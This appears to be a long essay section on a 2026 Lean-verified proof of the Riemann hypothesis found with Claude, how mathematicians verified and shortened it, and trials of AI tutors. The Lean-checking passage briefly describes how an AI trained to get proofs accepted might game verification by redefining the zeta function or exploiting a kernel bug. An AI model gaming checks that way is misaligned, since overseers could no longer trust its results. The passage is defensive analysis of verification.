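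In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes to change the incentive by having universities give credit for what he calls motivated explanations, much as they have for proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation introduces a new construction only after the reader has seen the problem it is meant to solve, whereas a proof usually starts with definitions. It may begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong and then correct it. It should also show why the theorem is the right one to ask about. Sanderson distinguishes this from popularization, since a motivated explanation may be for experts only.

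Sanderson concedes that no software will ever certify an explanation the way Lean certifies a proof. As a practical test, he suggests asking whether a reader can tell where each new idea came from. Most of the October manuscripts would fail this test. To show how little credit explaining mathematics has earned, he cites Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of expert introductions to the subject, and has said that winning a Fields Medal made him feel freer to do it.

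More credit would lead experts to spend more hours reading, but not enough by itself. If it persuaded the 100 experts in the earlier calculation to give half their time instead of a quarter, they would supply 50 of the 111 expert-weeks of reading needed each week. If clearer writing and help from AI also cut the time per manuscript from four weeks to two, the need would fall to about 56. Reading only one manuscript per problem would lower it to 29, which the experts could cover with time to spare. These figures assume that later batches are the same size as the first, which came from a model that had been in training for less than six weeks.

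## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was checked before it was read

OpenAI's October manuscripts were badly written, but they gave people a text to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared on November 20, 2026, consisted entirely of Lean code. Within a day, mathematicians were confident it was correct, although nobody, including the mathematician who released it, could explain it from beginning to end.

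### The hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveys 165 years of approaches to the problem. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657, the formula's error for the number of primes below x is less than √x · ln(x)/(8π), which is about 550 when x is one million.

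Riemann expressed the idea through the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.6 would therefore eventually produce errors much larger than √x.

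The new proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that describe the primes in sequences with equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

### A proof without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He released a four-page note that mentions the mathematics only in fragments, and an archive of Lean code with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the archive. According to Hales, Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, has 2.5 million lines and has had more than 700 contributors since 2017.

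Alpöge acknowledged in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also wrote that he was not publishing a version in ordinary prose because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, a number many commentators repeated before he said, a few days later, that it was a joke. *Riemann Hypothesis "250,000-Page Proof" Was a Joke* (Liberty Times, 2026) reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the humor, and that he apologized. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

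### Four questions to ask of a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post lists four questions that people should answer before they trust Lean code written by an AI.

One question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem that the author claims. Buzzard reports that 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of these the code never states the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

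Another question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People also need to confirm that the code proves the theorem exactly as stated. An AI could make a hard theorem easy to prove by changing a definition, for instance by giving the zeta function's name to a simpler function. Finally, people need to check whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another.

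Volunteers answered all four questions for the Riemann proof by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's code proves a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts had carefully vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, although *Riemann Hypothesis Proof Code Slashed by 99.5%* (Jay, 2026) reports that compiling it took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. To rule out altered definitions, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

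To guard against kernel bugs, volunteers exported the proof as raw data, which cannot run malicious code, and gave it to several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument if the usual axioms of set theory hold. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (individual definitions, lemmas and theorems) that the final theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

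Maier notes that a few of the slowest runs had not finished by the morning of November 22, but no check had rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks at MIT, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", a conclusion that did not require anyone to understand the ideas in the proof.

### What people still have to read

People did have to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause and shows what would happen without each one. In Mathlib's version, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. The statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

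The clause about 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction assigns it one, about −0.977. The first formal version of the hypothesis lacked this clause, and Buzzard and another mathematician pointed out the problem. Without the clause, the formal statement would have been trivially false if the arbitrary value had been 0. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, but someone had to consider the case to know that.

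The formal statements about L-functions need similar care. They cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. If Alpöge had allowed a real part of 0, the statement would have been false, because some L-functions have zeros there.

There are only about twenty lines to read because Mathlib already had the definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard says the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because a badly wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it's much weaker than an expert's reading. As AI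 systems invent more concepts of their own, people may have to learn a lot of new mathematics just to find out what a verified theorem means.

People must also trust the checkers. So many of them have accepted the Riemann proof that a shared bug is very unlikely.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a paper can come with a Lean proof even though Lean hasn't checked the paper's own argument. An AI that formalizes a written proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so the AI may use a different argument from the one in the paper.

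In a simple example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked Astra to turn this proof into Lean code, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written proof is still wrong.

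Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity. One step reverses a kind of differentiation, and the proof has to control how rough the output can be. The paper controls m derivatives of the output using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. The Lean result is therefore weaker and does not establish the paper's estimate. In a step about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code uses a substantially different argument and reaches a different bound.

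Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is true and don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. But people will learn from the paper, and Lean has not checked the paper's reasoning. A reader could believe a false lemma and use it elsewhere.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate faithfully. Their experiments are somewhat encouraging. When they asked Astra about each of the two suspected mismatches, it identified the difference in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they describe checking the comparison by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

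Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written proof that could differ from the code. The problem arises once somebody writes an account of the proof for people to read.

### A readable proof with problems

A very different proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, in a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned, after another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had spent months reading it. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models.

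Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself described the draft as far from ready. It would therefore be unfair to treat it as a finished proof that failed. Experts could start learning from Masullo's pages immediately, though after months they still couldn't rely on them. Alpöge's theorem was reliable enough to use after a day, but experts had learned almost nothing from it. AI also seems to have made prose much quicker to check, which should help anyone comparing a written account of a proof with its formal version.

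### How the code became shorter

Volunteers began trimming Alpöge's code at once. Jay reports that one project tried deleting everything the final theorem did not use. This removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. A larger effort had cut the code by about a fifth by November 26.

By then, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the whole proof. They released it on November 25 in two editions, one meant for reading and the other to be as short as possible.

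| Version | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Original | 17,507,967 |
| Trimmed by volunteers | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition | 477,927 |
| Compact edition | about 113,000 |

The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, some 220 times fewer than the original's 17 million, but only the smaller number leaves out comments and blank lines. Counting every line, the compact edition is about 155 times shorter. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, plus documentation and a guide to navigating it. An ordinary computer can build the new version in an hour or two if Mathlib is already installed.

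Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Its theorems are worded the same as the original's, but the two versions rely on different releases of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland reports that nobody has formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent. This matters little for the truth of the hypothesis, since each version passed its own checks.

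Progress then slowed. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes by November 27, but the proof stayed at about 480,000 lines and the number of declarations the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye concludes that the effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea. He may be right, but two days is a very short time to judge.

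### What people can now explain

The overall strategy is easy to describe. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into 14 components. The main step puts an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, after subtracting their expected size. For any small ε, the remainder of the sum up to x stays below x^(½ + 9ε) throughout some very long ranges of x, and there are such ranges beyond any given point.

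If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, it would add a wave to the sums that grows like x^0.6. Ignoring constant factors, the wave would reach a height of about 16 million when x is a trillion, which would exceed a ceiling of x^0.51, or about 1.3 million. The ceiling therefore rules out zeros with real part above ½. It also rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½, because the zeta function has a symmetry by which a zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6.

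The difficult part is proving that the ceiling holds. Alpöge's approach derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. That method relies on polynomials with multiplicity, meaning that they are zero many times over at the same point, as (t − 1)³ is at t = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain has about √x links, so for sums up to a trillion it would have about a million.

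The guide's contributors used Lean to check separately that the hypothesis follows if the ceiling holds. They found the argument for the ceiling in the code but checked only some of its steps one by one.

Rubinstein went further with a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, which he wrote with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. The first version, dated November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He aims for the style of classical number theory and works through the simplest case in full. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen more specific hypotheses, but it proves none of the thirteen outright. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and lists what remains to be written. It is an aid to study, but a reader who finished it would still have to take the hardest part of the proof on trust.

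Other guides give less detail about the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of every file in the original release. It colors each file by field of mathematics, but its classifier and a language model that read the files assigned the same field only about half the time.

### How much of the difficulty was in the writing

Most of the original length came from how the proof was written, since Anthropic's researchers and Claude removed more than 99% of it within five days without changing what the code proves. Ordinary pruning removes much less. For example, Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

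Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. But background material doesn't fully explain the proof's length. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument alone had about 1.2 million, roughly ten times as many as the entire compact edition, so the argument itself was badly inflated too.

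It's harder to say how many pages a good human account would need. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes that the original corresponded to 250,000. If it corresponded to 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310. That is probably too low, because Rubinstein's guide already has 265 pages without proofs of its thirteen hypotheses, and a line of the compact code may express more than a line of the original.

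For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky designed software to recognize familiar patterns in computer programs and replace each with a name, in the hope that the shorter program would be easier to understand. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that the size of a proof, measured relative to a shared library, may likewise indicate how comprehensible it is. Once a concept is in the library, a proof can use it without getting longer. If an AI keeps repeating an argument without naming it, its proof becomes longer and harder to follow.

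This explains much of what happened, but length alone doesn't determine how easy a proof is to read. The edition meant for people has about four times as much code as the compact one. Letovsky's measure also depends on whether the reader knows the library, since reducing theta lifts to a single word does little for someone who has never studied them.

This works only if the shared library is good. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably cause lasting damage.

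At least part of the difficulty that remains after the rewriting is mathematical. The proof draws on several advanced areas of number theory that few people know well, and its central idea is new. Dehaye, who once worked on a related part of the subject, examined the shorter version and still didn't find it elegant. Experts can already explain the proof's strategy and identify the parts they can't yet explain, so the difficulty doesn't suggest that the proof is beyond human understanding. But readers would still have to learn those areas of number theory, even if the proof were rewritten better.

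### What is gained and lost by accepting it now

Mathematicians benefit from the proof even if they never read it. Maier says that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer need the assumption. Volunteers have already combined the proof with earlier Lean code to establish Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. But some results assume the hypothesis for broader families of functions than Alpöge's proof covers, and those results still depend on that assumption.

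In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that an answer becomes a solution only when it has both a proof in the logical sense, which a machine can check, and a proof in the intelligible sense, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. They were writing in September about Navier–Stokes, but their argument applies even more strongly to the Riemann proof. They are equally critical of work that conveys a grand idea without establishing that it is true, and cite the complaint that one of Thurston's major theorems, announced without sufficiently complete proofs, became a roadblock for other researchers.

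They are right that something is missing, but this is a reason to keep working on the proof rather than to doubt the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede themselves call a formal proof a genuine and important contribution. Much of the disagreement may be about the word "solved", and mathematicians can avoid that dispute by reporting what they have verified separately from what they understand.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results produced with AI, with the most "digested" first. The Euler result, about fluids without friction, comes first because it has a human-readable proof. The Navier–Stokes result comes second because the strategy of its paper is broadly clear, but the paper still needs to be written properly. Unlike OpenAI's result, it needs no external force. The Riemann proof comes last because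 at that point it existed only in Lean.

Tao's ordering is more useful than simply classifying results as learnable or not, because a result can move up the list as people work on it. He expects the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but notes that people can at least ask its human author about it. That is an advantage over most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, although the author can answer only some questions because he has not mastered large parts of his own proof.

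Benjamin Friedman's essay in Proofs and Prompts, which calls belief in a Lean certificate an appeal to authority, also says that mathematicians learn by trying to break a claim. Someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can cross at no more than two. Friedman's teachers challenged his claims in this way even when they probably believed them. A proof assistant checks a proof against every possible logical objection, but the person who reads the result doesn't go through the exercise of trying to break the claim.

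The comparison between Lean and authority is a little unfair. A student who doubts a professor may have no way to check, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Rubinstein's checks using the scripts he published. Repeating them gives the same result and no more insight, though, so Friedman's point about learning still holds.

Letovsky suspects that critics of incomprehensible proofs are raising the standard because AI has met the old one, as people did after it mastered chess and translation. Some of them may be, but the general demand for understanding didn't arise in response to AI, since Thurston put understanding at the center of mathematics in 1994, long before an AI could prove anything of interest.

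So far, accepting the result early has not discouraged people from explaining it. Volunteers merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, and Rubinstein's first guide appeared within a day. But this is the most famous problem in mathematics, and even here Dehaye and his AI agents had been working for only about a day on what he expected to be a much shorter version of the proof when Anthropic released its own. His first reaction was to publish everything immediately to show that he had done the work. If a company can always produce the next simplification first, people may stop attempting them and lose one of the best ways to learn a proof.

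A rule that nobody may release a proof until people understand it would have kept this one private, perhaps for years, and very few people could have worked on understanding it. A rule that required only a human-readable description would have caused little delay, because Rubinstein and the AI tools wrote a 164-page one in about a day. But a company could meet that rule with a similar document that left the hardest steps unproved and was less frank about the gaps. To prevent this, somebody would have to compare the description with the code and question the people who claim to understand the proof.

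## What trials of AI tutors show about widening what people can learn

AI tools helped Rubinstein write a guide to the Riemann proof. If AI systems can both produce results and explain them, people might learn more as AI produces more. Trials of AI tutors are the main evidence on how much such teaching helps, though nearly all of them involve students learning material that teachers already understand. Most of these tutors are chatbots that explain a topic, set problems and respond to a student's attempts.

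Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

### Two trials with opposite results

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class. In fall 2023, 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard took two lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. In the first week, half worked at home with the tutor while the others attended class, and the next week they swapped. In class, students solved problems together and got feedback from the instructor, a method called active learning that tends to work better than lecturing.

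The students took a short test before and after each lesson. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that they scored an average of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and that their learning gains were about twice as large with the tutor. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a blog post by an economics lecturer, says the preprint put the advantage at 0.63 standard deviations. Shimabukuro (2025) gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 for the published paper. Students also spent less time on the AI lessons.

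This is an impressive result against a strong alternative, but each student had only one lesson with the tutor and was tested right after it. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that staff scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show whether students would have used the tutor on their own.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found that AI could also make students learn less. Their trial took place in the same semester at a large high school in Turkey, with 839 students in the main sample. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, students practiced on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

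The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually gave students the solution if they asked. The third had a guarded tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but not the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct answer to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

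| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The scores for the two AI groups add the estimated effect of AI to the average of the group without it.)

The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. It answered correctly only about half the time, but errors in its reasoning on a practice problem had no measurable effect on the matching exam problem, so its mistakes probably didn't cause the lower scores. Students most often just asked it for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch and missed the practice they needed.

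The guarded tutor avoided this harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it didn't raise exam scores. Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. An institution that relied on people's own reports to judge whether AI output is learnable could therefore be badly wrong.

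The two trials differ in the students' age, what the AI was compared with, and whether the material was new, so the tutors' design can't explain the whole difference between their results. In the Turkish trial, however, both chatbots used the same model, so the difference between their results is good evidence that their instructions mattered.

### Larger and longer trials

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later, and compared exam scores with those from earlier years. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, two members of the Turkish study's team, also worked on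 this trial.

Students in classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations on exams without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be small or very large. Li and colleagues compare this gain with a median of 0.10 in trials of school programs and an average of 0.47 for active learning in university science. Instructors built tools ranging from practice tutors to simulated business meetings, and the trial was too small to show which of these worked. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer.

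A two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee had a more modest result. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in remedial mathematics sessions who used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

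Khanmigo may have made little difference because students seldom used it. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A researcher who badly wants to understand a proof would probably ask more questions, but other experts may be no more interested in an obscure result than these students were in their exercises.

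The quality and price of tutoring seem to be smaller obstacles. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos between two practice tests for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about equally well, and the cheapest AI tutor cost less than seven cents per session. But no group spent the hour practicing alone, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

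### How a tutor helps and how it harms

A tutor can respond to a mistake while the student is still working on the problem. In the mathematics part of StudentBench, faster replies were correlated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. This doesn't establish cause, but it fits the long-standing view that prompt feedback helps people correct themselves before they lose interest or repeat the error.

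Tutors can also adjust the next step to the learner. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a personalized sequence of problems with a fixed one. Personalization raised scores on a written exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations, with no extra teaching time. The benefit is smaller than in the Harvard trial, but it comes from personalization alone, since both groups had instruction.

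A third benefit is that students can fill gaps in their background without holding up a class. Kelly Miller, who helped lead the Harvard trial, told the Harvard Gazette that well-prepared students are sometimes bored in class while others struggle to keep up. She suggested that supporting both was probably the tutor's biggest advantage. Kestin told KQED that AI was good at introducing new material, but seemed to help with basic homework problems and not advanced ones. That was an early impression of a tutor from 2023, and current models are much better at mathematics and physics.

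AI harms learning when it does the work that would have taught the learner something, but it can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and on another a week later, both taken without AI.

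The average combines two kinds of user whose results differed. Students who had AI do the writing handed in much better essays on the day, by about 0.54 standard deviations, but had no advantage a week later when they wrote without AI. Those who mainly asked AI to explain things showed almost no improvement in their first essays and some improvement in their second, though the estimate is imprecise. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may also have differed in motivation or ability.

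But saving effort isn't always harmful. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practiced writing with AI put in less effort than those who practiced without it, yet improved more on a test the next day. People who only saw an AI-written example did as well as those who practiced with AI. A good example may be enough to teach someone to write a better cover letter. Learning to use the idea behind a proof probably takes more work, and a mathematician who reads only an AI's summary may resemble the students who let AI write their essays.

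### Evidence from working adults

Trials with professionals are rarer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes one in which Autor and colleagues gave practicing patent lawyers access to AI for three months. AI improved their drafts, but only senior lawyers outperformed the control group on a later task without AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, though more of them did either well or badly. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the trial involved 133 lawyers and that the seniors' advantage was 0.45 standard deviations.

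This suggests that people learn more from AI when they already know enough to judge its output. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that the quarter of undergraduates with the weakest academic records gained very little. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI will help existing specialists more than it helps newcomers become specialists.

Professionals can also learn less with AI, or lose skills they had. Yao cites a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library did worse on a quiz, although those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library. In another study Yao cites, endoscopists found colon growths in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI to help find them, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterward. If supervisors lose skills this way, they will be less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

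Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so he or she inferred it from changes in practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among programmers who had not reached elite contests, this pattern was associated with slightly slower improvement. Among recent entrants who had reached a leading university contest that bans AI, a stronger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline. That could be because people who use AI well are more likely to qualify, or because talented programmers simply solve more problems on the first attempt.

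### What the trials leave untested

In both the Harvard and the Turkish trials, teachers supplied the tutor with correct solutions. The Turkish teachers also listed the mistakes students commonly make. Nobody can write such a list for a proof that no person has read, because nobody yet knows where readers will go wrong.

StudentBench gives some reason to think that AI can manage without such help, since its tutors planned their own lessons and wrote their own problems and answers. But the GRE tests standard material that appears in many textbooks, and students still disputed about 11% of one model's answers to mathematics problems. With a formally verified proof, Lean could confirm individual steps that a tutor cites, but not whether the tutor has correctly explained why the proof works.

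Follow-up is also usually short. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* counts 44 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, 31 of which lasted eight weeks or less. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found especially little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it to different problems, and a learnability requirement needs people to do both.

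None of these trials measured whether specialists understand a new AI-made result sooner or better with an AI tutor. The chess grandmasters had no tutor, and Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof with other experts as well as with AI, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning specialists to study one of OpenAI's October manuscripts with or without an AI tutor, then asking them to defend the argument and adapt its main idea to another problem.

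### Limits that tutoring can and cannot lift

AI teaching is most promising where people lose time to poor writing or gaps in their background knowledge. It can gather the parts of a definition scattered across fifty pages, or teach a number theorist the complexity theory that a paper assumes. But readers need time to think through even a perfect explanation.

In the earlier calculation for OpenAI's October manuscripts, the experts needed about 115 weeks to read a batch, and a new batch arrived every 26 weeks. Suppose a tutor removes part of the work on each manuscript.

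| Share of the work removed | Increase in reading speed | Weeks to finish the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 87 |
| 50% | 2 times | 58 |
| 75% | 4 times | 29 |
| 80% | 5 times | 23 |

The experts would keep up only if the tutor removed more than about 77% of the work. Even if the doubling in the Harvard trial carried over to research mathematics, they would still need 58 weeks. Test scores don't translate directly into reading speed, but nothing in the trials suggests a fivefold increase.

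Memory is harder to improve. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to AI answered about 63% of the questions correctly on the day and 55% a week later, compared with 56% and 50% for the others. The students with AI forgot at least as much as those without it. A tutor could schedule regular reviews, and people can look up facts they have forgotten, but to see how the parts of an argument fit together, they have to keep several of them in mind at once.

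People also have a limited number of working years, and they spend more of them in training as knowledge grows. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. Inventors respond by studying longer, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. All three trends appear in US patent data, where the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade.

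Jones found a similar change among Nobel laureates and great inventors. *Age and Great Invention* (2010) reports that by the end of the twentieth century, they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than their predecessors had at its start. They did not make up for the later start by staying productive longer.

Longer training may have other causes, such as competition for academic jobs. New knowledge can also reduce the burden by replacing old knowledge, as when a short modern proof spares students a long one. But specialization and teamwork have also risen, as we would expect if there were more to learn. If AI tutors cut two years from an inventor's training, they would undo a little over three decades of the rise in Jones's patent data. But people produced nearly all of the knowledge behind that rise, and AI may add to it much faster.

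AI tutors could eventually increase the number of specialists, especially by helping researchers move in from neighboring fields. The trials are somewhat encouraging because these researchers would learn established material before reaching the new result. They would still need time and motivation. A larger team can also divide a result among its members, but someone has to understand how the parts fit together well enough to notice an error that isn't visible in any single part.

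### Whether human understanding has a limit

All these limits restrict how much people can learn in a given time. A separate question is whether there are truths people could never learn, no matter how long they had.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out every computation that any other can. So can a person with pencil and paper. Deutsch infers that another kind of mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with technology. He considers the claim that part of the world has an explanation human reason can never grasp to be no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

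The step from computing to understanding is open to doubt, since a person can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works. Deutsch also relies on people's ability to invent new explanations. The history of science provides a lot of evidence for that ability, but the evidence comes from problems people have solved, so it can't show that they will eventually solve every problem.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human minds also evolved, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be free of such limits.

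McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about brain tissue, and we know the brain through the senses, which never reveal consciousness. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor the senses can give us the concept that would connect consciousness to the brain. The connection would still be an ordinary part of nature, and a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand, which answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural.

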